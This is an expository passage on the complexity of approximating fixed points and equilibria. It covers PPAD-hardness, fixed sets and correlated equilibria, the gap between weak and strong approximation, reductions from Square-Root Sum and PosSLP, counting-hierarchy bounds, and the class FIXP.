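In the hardness proof for Pure-Circuit, the oracle gate replaces the circuit that computes the signs at a grid point. A solution therefore gives neighbouring grid points that together have both signs in every coordinate, and finding such points takes 2^Ω(d) queries. The new circuit has O(d³) nodes, so solving a circuit with V nodes can take 2^Ω(V^(1/3)) queries.

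To use this in a min-max problem, the proof extends the hidden Boolean function to a smooth function on the cube. The extension has the correct value whenever every input is within 1/6 of 0 or 1, and computing its value and derivatives at any point takes at most one oracle query. An algorithm that queries f and its gradient therefore gets little more information about the hidden function than one that queries the oracle gate directly.

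### Fixed sets and correlated equilibria

Correlated equilibria are easy to approximate when each player has a short list of actions, but the methods become much slower when players choose points from a high-dimensional set. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that the problem can be PPAD-hard in the high-dimensional case.

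They use fixed sets, which generalize fixed points. A fixed set of F is a finite, non-empty set of points, each of which is a weighted average of the images of points in the set. A single fixed point is a fixed set, and so is a cycle. For F(x) = 1 − x on [0,1], {0, 1} is a fixed set, although F moves each of its points across the whole interval.

Fixed sets arise from the game in which Alice chooses x to match Bob's point y, Bob chooses y to match F(x), and each is penalized by the squared distance from their target. If a mediator recommends x to Alice, her best reply is the average of the points that Bob might have received, so in a correlated equilibrium this average must be x. Likewise, each y recommended to Bob must be the average of F(x) over the points x that Alice might have received. Each x is therefore an average of values of F at other recommended points.

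An approximate fixed set is easy to find if it may contain many points. We start at any point and apply F repeatedly to get a list of T points, each after the first being the image of the one before. If we treat the last point as the predecessor of the first, only that step has an error. This error is at most 1 in the averaged norm, so the average over all T steps is at most 1/T.

Anagnostides and colleagues show that this trade-off between accuracy and size is necessary. For every C there is a c such that finding a fixed set with at most d^C points and error d^−c is PPAD-hard. The resulting hardness of correlated equilibria has the same limits. They also prove that randomized algorithms need 2^Ω(d/log d) payoff queries for this task.

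The proof has to recover an approximate fixed point from a fixed set. For a cycle of k points, it is enough to scale down the displacement by replacing F with F_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αF(x) for a small α. Each step then has length at most α, so all k points lie within kα of each other. Their displacements under F sum to zero around the cycle, and they are nearly equal because the points are close together. Each displacement therefore has length at most (L + 1)kα.

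In a general fixed set, points that average one another may be far apart even for small α. The proof therefore combines several copies of F with different values of α into one map of higher dimension. A fixed set of this map gives a fixed set for each of these values, all with the same weights. An entropy argument shows that with enough copies, at least one of these fixed sets contains an approximate fixed point of F.

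The payoffs in this game are quadratic. When each player chooses from a polytope and has a payoff linear in their own choice, hardness at an exponentially small error holds unconditionally. For an inverse polynomial error, the hardness proof assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture.

The complexity of computing a correlated equilibrium is still unknown for the special case of games with sequential moves, such as poker. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) rules out one approach by proving that every learning rule needs exponentially many rounds to bring a player's average regret down to an inverse polynomial in d, if regret counts every possible way of replacing some strategies with others.

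### How strong the evidence for hardness is

All these results assume PPAD ≠ P, which is unproven because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. One reason to believe it is that no algorithm can solve End-of-Line quickly if it uses the circuits S and P only as black boxes. Rubinstein cites the matching black-box bounds as a reason to believe his stronger hypothesis. But these bounds don't apply to algorithms that exploit the structure of the circuits. The simplex method for linear programming also follows a path that can be exponentially long, but other methods solve linear programs in polynomial time.

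The lack of fast algorithms is weaker evidence. Economists, game theorists and computer scientists have worked on equivalent problems since the 1960s, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for all the others. But researchers had also searched for decades for a subexponential algorithm for 3SAT before one appeared in 2026.

Cryptography gives evidence that End-of-Line is hard even when an algorithm can inspect the circuits. In 2015, Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen built hard instances from indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs with the same length and behaviour. Their program takes a number i with a valid digital signature and returns a signature for i + 1. Starting from the signature for 1, reaching 2^100 takes about 2^100 runs of the program, and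 jumping ahead would require forging a signature.

Each vertex also stores signatures for a few earlier numbers, chosen so that every step on the path can be reversed. Strings without valid signatures are isolated points. The end of any path solves End-of-Line, so without the signatures there might be other paths with ends that are easy to find.

Obfuscation was a doubtful assumption at the time, since researchers had broken several proposed constructions. In 2021, Ruta Jawale, Yael Tauman Kalai, Dakshita Khurana and Rachel Zhang proved PPAD-hardness assuming only that learning with errors takes at least subexponential time. This problem is to solve a system of linear equations with small random errors, and current encryption standards rely on a variant of it. The path in the 2021 proof consists of the successive states of a long computation, each with a short proof that the computation reaches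 it.

This is the best evidence that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, because it covers white-box access and shows how to generate hard instances. It supports Rubinstein's hypothesis less strongly, because the cryptographic constructions produce circuits polynomially larger than the secrets they protect. They may therefore imply only that End-of-Line takes time 2^(s^c) for some small constant c.

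## When a small residual is far from every fixed point

The PPAD-hardness results show that points with a small residual can be hard to find. Even when we have such a point, it may be as far from every fixed point as the domain allows.

### Points near a fixed point

Conversely, a point close enough to a fixed point always has a small residual, since any point within ε/(L + 1) of a fixed point has residual at most ε. Even if L is exponentially large, getting within this distance requires only polynomially many more digits of accuracy.

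Etessami and Yannakakis extend this result to every polynomially continuous family of maps. They choose δ ≤ ε/2 so small that points within δ of each other have images within ε/2 of each other. F then moves any point within δ of a fixed point by at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

For games, we can directly bound the incentive to deviate. Suppose n players have m actions each, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and every probability is within δ of its value in some Nash equilibrium. Changing one player's probabilities by up to δ each changes any expected payoff by at most mδ/2. A player's gain from switching to an action is the payoff from that action, which depends on the other n − 1 players' mixed strategies, minus the current payoff, which depends on all n. At the equilibrium this gain is at most zero, so here it is at most (2n − 1)mδ/2. For three players with ten actions each, this bound is 25δ, so probabilities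 within 0.0004 of their equilibrium values give a 0.01-Nash equilibrium.

### Maps that barely move any point

To see that the converse fails, let F(x) = min(1, x + η) on [0,1], with η = 10^-6. This map has Lipschitz constant 1, and its only fixed point is 1. The point 0 has a residual of one millionth but lies at distance 1 from the fixed point. Every point up to 1 − η has the same residual, so the residual does not even distinguish 0 from 0.9. (For a contraction, by contrast, the residual limits the distance to the fixed point.)

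If we start at 0 and apply F repeatedly, we need a million steps to reach 1. Bisection gets within a millionth of 1 in twenty queries because it uses only the sign of F(x) − x, not its size.

A fixed point can also disappear when the map changes slightly. Lipton (2009), in *Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem is Unstable*, points out that this happens where the graph of F touches the diagonal without crossing it. For example, the map

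F(x) = x + (1 − x)(x − 1/4)²

has fixed points at 1/4 and 1. If we add 10^-6 · (1 − x) to it, only the fixed point at 1 remains. The point 1/4 now has a residual of 7.5 × 10^-7, and the nearest fixed point is 0.75 away.

Lipton also gives a small game with this kind of instability. Let e be a tiny positive number.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | Row 1 − e, Column e | Row 0, Column 0 |
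| Row plays bottom | Row 1, Column 0 | Row e/2, Column 1 |

Row always does better by playing bottom, and Column's best reply to bottom is right, so (bottom, right) is the only Nash equilibrium. At (top, left), Row can gain only e by switching and Column would lose by switching, so (top, left) is an e-Nash equilibrium, even though both players choose different actions than in the exact equilibrium. If we raise Row's two payoffs from top to 1 + e and e, top becomes the better action and (top, left) becomes the only Nash equilibrium.

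### Doubly exponentially small residuals

In these examples, the tiny number is part of the description of the map or game, and writing down 2^-k takes about k bits. Repeated squaring produces far smaller numbers from a short description. Consider a map with coordinates h_0, ..., h_m and x, all between 0 and 1, that sends

- h_0 to 1/2,
- h_i to the square of h_(i−1), for i from 1 to m,
- x to min(1, x + h_m).

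At a fixed point, h_0 = 1/2, h_1 = 1/4, h_2 = 1/16 and, in general, h_i = 2^(−2^i). Since h_m is positive, x must be 1. If we keep these values of h_i but set x = 0, the map moves only x, by 2^(−2^m).

| Squarings m | Number of coordinates | Residual at distance 1 from the fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2^-8, about 0.004 |
| 5 | 7 | 2^-32, about 2 × 10^-10 |
| 10 | 12 | 2^-1024, about 6 × 10^-309 |
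| 20 | 22 | 2^-1048576, about 10^-315,653 |

The Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is 2 for every m in the table, so the gap does not come from a steep map. With eleven squarings, the residual is 2^-2048, which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to 0. A program that tested for a fixed point by computing the residual in double precision would accept x = 0 as an exact fixed point.

This family also satisfies both conditions for membership in PPAD. Computing each coordinate takes at most one squaring, so the values stay short, unlike those of the map x^(2^k). Weak approximation is therefore in PPAD for every ε that we can write down. But to exclude the point with x = 0, ε would have to be less than 2^(−2^m), which takes about 2^m bits to write as a fraction, or more than a trillion bits for m = 40.

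Here x = 1 is obvious from the formula. If x instead moved up or down depending on which of two tiny numbers was larger, the answer would no longer be obvious. This is how strong approximation becomes hard even with white-box access.

### Games with three or more players

Games can square numbers too, because a player's expected payoff can depend on the product of two opponents' probabilities. In the addition gadget from the PPAD-hardness proof, the helper W earned 1 from action A for each of X and Y who played 1. If W instead earns 1 from A only when both play 1, the expected payoff from A is xy, and in equilibrium Z plays 1 with probability xy. If X and Y each play 1 with probability h, Z plays 1 with probability h².

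Etessami and Yannakakis use a different gadget, based on a 1979 construction by V. Bubelis, which can also divide and gives the game a unique equilibrium. They start with a circuit that takes 1/2 and squares it m times to get t = 2^(−2^m), then adds t to itself to get 2t. They turn the circuit into a ten-player game, then turn that into a three-player game. In its only equilibrium, player 1 chooses action 1 with probability t/K and action 2 with probability 2t/K, where K is ten times the number of gates.

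A fourth player now guesses player 1's action, choosing only between 1 and 2. A correct guess earns 1, and the guess doesn't affect the other players' payoffs. Guessing 2 earns 2t/K on average and guessing 1 earns t/K, so in equilibrium player 4 always guesses 2. If player 4 always guesses 1 instead, their expected payoff falls by t/K, and the other players still have no reason to deviate. This gives a t/K-Nash equilibrium at distance 1 from the only exact equilibrium. With ten squarings, t/K is about 5 × 10^-311.

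Player 4 has almost no incentive to switch, but anyone who used this profile to predict player 4's equilibrium action would predict the wrong action with certainty.

For three players, Etessami and Yannakakis have player 3 make the guess. They add two guessing actions for player 3 and one new action for player 2. The payoffs are similar to those in matching pennies and make player 3 guess with probability almost 1. As before, changing the guess lowers player 3's payoff by less than t but changes one probability by almost 1.

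In terms of the size s of the game, they prove that for some constant c > 0, an ε-Nash equilibrium with

ε = 2^(−2^Ω(s^c))

can be at distance 1 from the only equilibrium of a four-player game. For three players, the distance is at least 1 minus an exponentially small number. Because every ε-Nash equilibrium has a residual of at most a small multiple of ε under Nash's map, the same gap exists between weak and strong approximation for that map.

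### Why two-player games behave better

In a two-player game, an action's expected payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so payoffs cannot encode the product of two unknown probabilities in this way. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that for every two-player game and every rational δ > 0, there is an ε with polynomially many bits such that every ε-Nash equilibrium is within δ of an exact one.

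The proof starts from an ε-Nash equilibrium. An action is rare if its probability is at most √ε. Every other action must earn within √ε of the best reply. Otherwise the player could gain more than ε by moving more than √ε of probability to an action that earns more than √ε extra.

We now look for a nearby profile with the smallest possible z such that

- every rare action has probability at most z,
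- every other action earns within z of the best reply,
- each player's best reply is the same action as before.

These conditions are linear, so minimizing z subject to them is a linear program. To keep its coefficients short, the proof first rounds the given probabilities to multiples of δ/2. The original profile satisfies the conditions with z = √ε, so the smallest z is at most √ε.

The smallest z in a linear program with rational coefficients is a fraction of at most q bits, where q is polynomial in the length of the program, so it is either 0 or at least 2^-q. If ε is small enough that √ε < 2^-q, the smallest z must be 0. The rare actions then have probability 0 and all the others are best replies, so the profile is an exact Nash equilibrium close to the original one.

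Lipton's game shows that ε may still have to be exponentially small. With e = 2^-k, each payoff takes only about k bits, but an e-Nash equilibrium can be at distance 1 from the exact one. With three players, the conditions on z would contain products of unknown probabilities, and the smallest positive z could be doubly exponentially small.

### Why queries cannot locate a fixed point in the plane

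*Optimal Solution of Nonlinear Equations* (Sikorski, 2001) proves that strong approximation of Lipschitz maps with black-box access is impossible even in two dimensions, because the worst-case number of queries is infinite. This holds for any Lipschitz constant L above 1, even if the algorithm knows L. McKelvey and McLennan's deformation argument gives a similar conclusion for maps known only to be continuous.

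To see why, suppose a deterministic algorithm makes at most T queries on the unit square. An adversary keeps track of a vertical strip that contains no query. At first, this is the whole square except its left and right sides. When a query falls inside the strip, the adversary keeps the part to the left or right of the query, whichever is wider. After T queries, the strip is still at least 2^-T wide.

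Each answer moves the queried point horizontally towards the remaining strip, by η = 2^-(T+1). For T = 3, η is 0.0625, and the queries might go like this:

| Query | Answer | Remaining strip |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5625, 0.5) | x between 0.5 and 1 |
| (0.75, 0.5) | (0.6875, 0.5) | x between 0.5 and 0.75 |
| (0.6, 0.9) | (0.6625, 0.9) | x between 0.6 and 0.75 |

Two maps fit these answers. Both push every point outside the strip horizontally towards it by η. Inside the strip, the horizontal push changes linearly from η rightward at the left edge to η leftward at the right edge, and is 0 only on the centre line, x = 0.675. One map also pushes points inside the strip up, stopping at the top of the square, and the other pushes them down, stopping at the bottom. This vertical push is largest on the centre line and falls linearly to 0 at the edges of the strip.

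A fixed point must lie on the centre line, where the horizontal push is 0. The first map's only fixed point is therefore (0.675, 1), and the second's is (0.675, 0). Any point the algorithm returns is at least 1/2 away from one of them.

The horizontal push never increases the horizontal distance between two points, and we can make the vertical push arbitrarily gentle, so the Lipschitz constant of both maps can be arbitrarily close to 1. Chen and colleagues' result for non-expansive maps covers L = 1 in the maximum norm. In higher dimensions, we can send every additional coordinate to 1/2.

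The algorithm can determine the fixed point's horizontal position to within the width of the strip. It cannot determine the vertical position, because finitely many query points do not divide a square, and a strip from top to bottom always fits between them. On an interval, each query divides the domain in two, so bisection works, and Sikorski proves that a version of it is optimal.

Weak approximation is easy for the maps in this construction. Every query already has a residual of 2^-(T+1), including the first.

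### One map or a family of maps

Some theorems seem to imply the opposite. Anderson (1986), in *"Almost" implies "near"*, defined a formal language in which it makes sense to say that an object almost satisfies a property, and proved that such an object is near one that satisfies the property exactly. His examples include Brouwer fixed points and market equilibria.

For fixed points, Etessami and Yannakakis report that Anderson refers to a theorem by Harold Kuhn and J. G. MacKinnon. For every continuous map F and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every point with residual below δ is within ε of a fixed point. To prove this, consider the points of the domain that are at distance ε or more from every fixed point. They form a closed and bounded set, on which the residual is continuous and never 0. The residual therefore has a positive minimum on this set, and we can take δ to be that minimum.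 (If there are no such points, any δ will do.)

For the map min(1, x + η), the smallest residual among points at least ε from the fixed point is the smaller of ε and η. With η = 10^-6, only a residual below one millionth guarantees that a point is within 1/2 of the fixed point. Studying this one map as ε shrinks hides the problem, because once ε is below η, the residual of a point within ε of 1 equals its distance from 1, and we can take δ = ε.

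Anderson shows that for a class of smooth maps, δ is proportional to ε. Smoothness alone does not guarantee this. In the earlier example where the graph touches the diagonal at 1/4, δ shrinks like ε², and the point 0.251 has a residual of only about 7.5 × 10^-7. Even where δ is proportional to ε, the constant depends on the map and can be extremely small.

Etessami and Yannakakis explain that Anderson's theorems and the black-box result describe opposite extremes. Anderson considers one map at a time, so δ may depend on the map in any way. A black-box algorithm must work for all L-Lipschitz maps, and no single δ works for all of them, because the strip in the adversary's construction can be arbitrarily thin. A problem such as finding Nash equilibria lies in between, because each game has one explicitly given map. Every game has a suitable δ, but with three or more players, the number of bits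 needed to write it down can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

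## Why strong approximation is harder than weak

Finding a point near an exact fixed point can mean deciding which of two nearly equal numbers is larger. Etessami and Yannakakis made this precise by reducing two comparison problems to the strong approximation of Nash equilibria. Nobody knows how to solve either problem, or even check an answer, in polynomial time.

### Square-Root Sum

Rounded to three decimal places, √10 + √11 and √5 + √18 are both 6.479. With more digits, the first is about 6.47890 and the second about 6.47871. In the standard form of the Square-Root Sum problem, we are given positive integers d_1, ..., d_n and k and have to decide whether

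√d_1 + ... + √d_n ≤ k.

There is a polynomial-time test for equality, so we can run that first and then compute digits until the two sides differ. The difficulty is that we may need a great many digits. To get a guarantee, consider the 2^n expressions k ± √d_1 ± ... ± √d_n. Changing the sign of one root only reorders them, so their product contains only even powers of each root and is an integer. Suppose that none of them is 0. The product is then at least 1 in absolute value, and no factor exceeds B = k + √d_1 + ... + √d_n, so the sum of the roots differs from k by at least

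1/B^(2^n − 1).

For n = 20 and B = 4000, this guarantees a difference within the first 3.8 million decimal places. For n = 100, the guarantee requires more than 10^30 places. The true gaps may be much larger, but nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits is always enough.

Square-Root Sum often arises in geometry, because the distance between two points with whole-number coordinates is the square root of a whole number. The distance from (0,0) to (1,3), for example, is √10. To check that a tour through given cities has length at most k, we must compare a sum of square roots with k. For this reason, nobody knows whether the travelling salesman problem with exact Euclidean distances is in NP. *Convexity is overrated* (Pak, 2026) shows that computing exact shortest distances along the boundary of a four-dimensional polytope is also at least as hard as Square-Root Sum.

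### PosSLP

The second problem, PosSLP, is about whole numbers. We are given a circuit that starts from 0 and 1 and uses addition, subtraction and multiplication, and we have to decide whether its output N is positive. ("SLP" stands for "straight-line program", another name for such a circuit.)

A circuit with few gates can use repeated squaring to produce a number far too long to write out. If the last gate subtracts one such number from another and their leading digits agree, the sign of the result, N, depends on later digits.

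We can avoid long numbers by reducing the result of every gate modulo a small prime p, which gives the remainder of N modulo p. This provides a fast randomized test of whether N = 0. If N is not 0 and the circuit has s gates, N has at most about 2^s bits and therefore at most about 2^s prime factors, so a random prime with a few times s bits is very unlikely to divide it. But the remainder modulo one prime does not determine the sign of N, since 3 and −4 leave the same remainder modulo 7. Etessami and Yannakakis find it reasonable to conjecture that PosSLP is not in NP.

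PosSLP is at least as hard as Square-Root Sum, because a circuit can approximate square roots by Newton's method. To approximate √d, the method repeatedly replaces a guess x by (x + d/x)/2. For d = 10 and a first guess of 3, the next three guesses have errors of about 0.004, 3 × 10^-6 and 1.5 × 10^-12. The number of correct digits roughly doubles each time, so 22 steps are enough for 3.8 million digits. The circuit can compute numerators and denominators separately, and finding the sign of the difference between the sum of the approximate roots and the target is then a PosSLP question.

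More generally, imagine a computer that adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and compares fractions of any length exactly, in one time step each. Eric Allender, Peter Bürgisser, Johan Kjeldgaard-Pedersen and Peter Bro Miltersen proved that the yes-or-no problems it solves in polynomial time are exactly those that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time with an oracle for PosSLP. (The computer must not be able to round fractions down to whole numbers. With that operation it could solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.)

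### A fixed point that reveals a sign

Suppose some coordinates of a map compute two unequal numbers a and b. We add a coordinate x and let the map send

x to x + a − b, cut off to [0,1].

If a is larger, x rises until it reaches 1, and if b is larger, x falls until it reaches 0. The only fixed point therefore has x = 1 in the first case and x = 0 in the second, so any approximation of x with an error below 1/2 is enough to determine which number is larger.

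For square roots, we can build the whole map directly. If c is between 0 and 1, the map that sends y to y + c − y², clipped to [0,1], has the single fixed point y = √c. To compare √10 + √11 with √5 + √18, we divide all four roots by 8 so that both sums are below 1, and use four coordinates with c = 10/64, 11/64, 5/64 and 18/64. We use a fifth coordinate, x, to compare the sum of the first two with the sum of the last two. When the first four coordinates have their fixed-point values, each application of the map raises x by about 0.000024 until it reaches 1. The fixed point therefore has x = 1, but the point with x = 0 has a residual of only about 0.000024.

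PosSLP takes more preparation. First we get rid of subtraction by writing every value u as a difference u₁ − u₂ of two non-negative numbers. Then

- u − v = (u₁ + v₂) − (u₂ + v₁),
- uv = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂) − (u₁v₂ + u₂v₁).

We first replace N with 2N − 1, which is positive exactly when N is and is never 0 because it is odd. We then write 2N − 1 as A − B, where we compute A and B using only additions and multiplications. Since 2N − 1 is not 0, A and B differ.

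We still have to fit A and B into [0,1]. Dividing them by one huge number would work, but that number may be too long to write down. Instead, we arrange the gates in layers and multiply all values in layer k by a scale t_k, with t_1 = 1/2 and t_(k+1) = t_k². If two gates in layer k have the true values V and W, their coordinates are t_kV and t_kW. Products then have the right scale for the next layer automatically, and sums need one extra factor of t_k:

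- (t_kV)(t_kW) = t_(k+1)VW,
- t_k(t_kV + t_kW) = t_(k+1)(V + W).

To carry a value unchanged to the next layer, we also multiply it by t_k. The scales themselves are coordinates, each the square of the one before. For example, here is a circuit that compares 3 · 3 with 4 · 2:

| Layer | Scale | True values | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1, 2 | 1/4, 2/4 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 2, 3, 4 | 2/16, 3/16, 4/16 |
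| 4 | 1/256 | 8, 9 | 8/256, 9/256 |

The construction does not require division. The largest true value at most doubles or squares from one layer to the next, so it never exceeds 1/√t_k. The scaled value is therefore at most √t_k, which is below 1.

Capping every coordinate at 1 gives a map from the cube to itself. This map has exactly one fixed point, because each layer determines the next. In the example, x rises by 1/256 per application. In a circuit with 14 layers, x may move by as little as 2^-8192 per application.

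The map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 4 in the maximum norm, and each coordinate takes only a few arithmetic operations to compute. Weak approximation for these maps is therefore in PPAD, while strong approximation of the single coordinate x, even to within 0.49, solves PosSLP.

### Games with a unique equilibrium

Etessami and Yannakakis extend this argument to games. They prove that for every constant ε > 0, both Square-Root Sum and PosSLP reduce in polynomial time to a problem about three-player games. The game is guaranteed to have a unique Nash equilibrium, in which a particular action has probability either 0 or at least 1 − ε, and the problem is to decide which. With four players, the probability is exactly 0 or 1. In both cases, approximating this probability to within any constant below 1/2 is enough to decide, if ε is small enough.

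The proof uses the same chain of games as the example of an ε-Nash equilibrium at distance 1 from the only exact one. A ten-player game is reduced to a three-player game, and then a fourth player is added who guesses player 1's action. The proof starts from the scaled circuit, so player 1 now chooses two specific actions with probabilities proportional to a and b, and the fourth player's guess in equilibrium shows which number is larger. If player 3 makes the guess instead, player 3 must also keep playing the original game, but does so with probability at most ε.

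Etessami and Yannakakis also describe a more direct reduction from Square-Root Sum. Bubelis had shown how to encode a root of a polynomial as player 1's payoff in a three-player game. For example, the polynomial z² − 10 is negative at 3 and positive at 4, so it gives a game with payoff √10. Encoding a whole sum of n square roots this way would require a polynomial of degree up to about 2^n. They therefore build a small game for each root, use games similar to matching pennies to turn the payoffs into probabilities, and add the probabilities.

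A game can have many equilibria even when the probabilities compute the right numbers. In the addition gadget from the PPAD-hardness proof, if both inputs are 0, the output Z is 0 in every equilibrium, but the helper W may play B with any probability from 1/2 to 1, so there are infinitely many equilibria. Uniqueness matters because finding a particular equilibrium, such as the one with the highest payoff, can be NP-hard even with two players. Here there is only one equilibrium, so the difficulty does not come from having to choose.

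With three players, strong approximation remains just as hard even if we know that the game has only one equilibrium and that every action has positive probability in it. The task is then to tell whether an action's probability is below ε or above 1 − ε. In a two-player game, by contrast, once we know which actions have positive probability in some equilibrium, we can find such an equilibrium by linear programming.

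### What an NP algorithm would imply

If strong approximations of three-player equilibria always had short certificates that we could check in polynomial time, then Square-Root Sum and PosSLP would both be in NP. To prove that a sum of square roots is at most k, we would construct the game and present an approximate equilibrium with its certificate. Every yes-or-no problem that the imaginary computer with exact fractions solves in polynomial time would also be in NP, as would the travelling salesman problem with Euclidean distances.

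We can verify an ε-Nash equilibrium without a separate certificate by calculating each player's incentive to deviate. If we mistook an ε-Nash equilibrium for a point near an exact one, we would seem to have proved that Square-Root Sum is in NP. Etessami and Yannakakis give this as an example of the false conclusions that can follow from confusing the two.

Their theorem means that anyone who places strong approximation in NP must also solve two open problems. It does not prove that strong approximation is intractable, because Square-Root Sum may have a polynomial-time algorithm that nobody has found. *How (and when) can you fit examples to logic-based hypothesis classes* (2026) points out that Square-Root Sum is not even known to be P-hard.

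The main evidence that strong approximation takes more than polynomial time is that it is PPAD-hard. A strong approximation to a fixed point of Nash's map also yields a weak one, and finding a weak one is already PPAD-hard. The reductions from Square-Root Sum and PosSLP are evidence that strong approximation may lie outside both PPAD and NP.

Strong approximation of equilibria is also not known to be NP-hard, and Etessami and Yannakakis suspect that NP-hardness would not be easy to prove. If a game has only one equilibrium, the imaginary computer could use the equilibrium's exact probabilities to verify either answer to a yes-or-no question about that equilibrium. No problem whose yes and no answers can both be verified this way is known to be NP-hard.

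### The best upper bounds

For a long time, the best known bound for both problems was PSPACE. The better bounds use the class PP. A yes-or-no problem is in PP if some randomized polynomial-time algorithm accepts with probability above 1/2 exactly when the answer is yes. That probability may exceed 1/2 by only an exponentially small amount, so repeating the algorithm a reasonable number of times may not reveal the answer. PP is the first level of the counting hierarchy. At each higher level, the algorithm can also query an oracle for the level below. The whole hierarchy lies within PSPACE.

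In 2006, Allender et al. placed PosSLP and Square-Root Sum in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy, which makes it unlikely that either problem is PSPACE-complete. Meiburg's *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026), written almost entirely by ChatGPT, lowered the bound to BPP^PP, which is contained in the second level. A randomized polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for PP can therefore solve both problems with a small probability of error. A deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can solve them with an oracle for NP^PP.

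The new proof recovers the sign of N from its remainders modulo exponentially many small numbers. A weighted sum of these remainders equals a whole number plus N times a tiny positive number. The fractional part of the sum is therefore just above 0 if N is positive and just below 1 if N is negative. Multiplying the sum by a suitable power of two makes this difference large enough to detect, and the proof uses the PP oracle to evaluate the exponentially long sum.

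Neither bound puts the problems in P or NP, and as of November 2026, Pak lists both questions as open. A proof that PosSLP has no polynomial-time algorithm also seems far off, because it would show that P ≠ PP, which nobody knows how to prove. If P equalled PP, an algorithm could answer every oracle query itself in polynomial time, and PosSLP would be in P.

The PSPACE bound for strong approximation comes from bisection. We start with a box of strategy profiles that contains an equilibrium, halve it along one coordinate, test which half contains an equilibrium, and repeat with that half. With d coordinates, about d·log₂(1/ε) tests are enough. Each test decides whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is the decision problem for the existential theory of the reals.

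Meiburg proved that this problem lies in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy, and OpenAI released an independent proof for the 26th level on 6 October 2026. Strong approximation of Nash equilibria therefore takes polynomial time with an oracle from the counting hierarchy, which improves on Etessami and Yannakakis's PSPACE bound.

### Single bits of an equilibrium

Even a close approximation of an equilibrium probability may not determine its first binary digit exactly. If the approximation is 0.5 with an error of up to 10^-9, the true value could be slightly below 1/2, where the first digit is 0, or at least 1/2, where it is 1.

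Bits far beyond the binary point are even harder to compute. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that computing a chosen bit of the unique equilibrium is #P-hard if the input gives the bit's position in binary. #P is the class of problems of counting solutions, such as counting the ways to assign n people to n jobs they are qualified for.

To see how a digit can contain such a count, take two people who can each do either of two jobs. We represent the first job by X and the second by X², and multiply one factor for each person:

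(X + X²)(X + X²) = X² + 2X³ + X⁴.

The coefficient of X³ is 2, the number of ways to fill both jobs. For X = 100, the product is 102,010,000, and the 2 is one of its digits. With n jobs, we use the powers X, X², X⁴, X⁸ and so on, and read the coefficient of X^(2^n − 1). The only way to write 2^n − 1 as a sum of n of these exponents is to use each one once, so the coefficient counts the assignments that fill every job.

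A circuit computes the product quickly by repeated squaring. If X is a power of two, the count appears as a block of binary digits, and scaling the circuit as above only moves the block. For 50 people, the block begins more than 10^17 bits from the end of the number, but we can write its position in about 60 bits. We learn nothing about the block's bits from an approximation to polynomially many digits.

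### Market prices

Equilibrium prices are as hard to approximate as equilibrium strategies. Etessami and Yannakakis study markets where prices are scaled to sum to 1 and arithmetic formulas give the excess demand for each good. They show that even when such a market has a unique equilibrium, determining whether a particular good's equilibrium price is very close to 0 or very close to 1 is at least as hard as Square-Root Sum and PosSLP.

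The link between fixed points and prices goes back to Hirofumi Uzawa in 1962. Given a map F of the simplex to itself, we define the excess demand at prices p as

g(p) = F(p) − μp, where μ = (p · F(p))/(p · p).

The factor μ makes p · g(p) = 0, so the total value of excess demand is always 0, as economic theory requires. At an equilibrium, no good has positive excess demand, so every good with a positive price must have excess demand exactly 0. If a good has price 0, its excess demand is F_i(p), which cannot be negative, so it is also 0. Hence F(p) = μp. The coordinates of F(p) and of p each sum to 1, so μ = 1 and p is a fixed point of F.

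## FIXP and exact methods for maps given by algebraic formulas

The reductions from Square-Root Sum and PosSLP show only that strong approximation is at least as hard as those two problems. Etessami and Yannakakis defined the class FIXP to describe the difficulty of strong approximation exactly. FIXP contains the problems of finding fixed points of maps built from ordinary arithmetic. For such a map, "x is a fixed point" is a statement about polynomials. Algorithms can decide such statements, so they can locate a fixed point that no finite number of queries would find.

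### Semi-algebraic maps

A set of points is semi-algebraic if we can define it by combining finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". A disc and a triangle with one corner missing are both semi-algebraic, but the set of whole numbers is not. A map F is semi-algebraic if its graph, the set of all pairs (x, F(x)), is a semi-algebraic set.

Every circuit of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions, max and min with rational constants computes a semi-algebraic map. If we fix which input each max and min gate passes on, every output is a ratio of two polynomials, and there are only finitely many ways to fix this. In practice it is shorter to introduce one variable for each gate and write down what the gate does:

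| Gate | Polynomial conditions |
|---|---|
| g = a · b | g = ab |
| g = a / b | gb = a |
| g = max(a, b) | g ≥ a, g ≥ b and (g − a)(g − b) = 0 |

For the max gate, the equation makes g equal to a or b, and the inequalities make it the larger one. To say that x is a fixed point, we add equations that set each output equal to the corresponding input.

The map F(x) = (1 + x²)/4 sends the interval [0,1] into [1/4, 1/2]. Its fixed points satisfy x² − 4x + 1 = 0, which has the roots 2 − √3 and 2 + √3. Only the first, about 0.26795, lies in the interval. So multiplying a variable by itself once is enough to make the only fixed point irrational.

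### FIXP and what it means to solve a problem in it

An instance of a basic FIXP problem describes a polytope, by linear inequalities with rational coefficients, and a circuit that maps the polytope to itself. The solutions are the circuit's fixed points. Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues point out in *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) that it is not clear how to check whether a circuit ever divides by zero or maps a point outside the polytope, so the definition assumes that it does neither.

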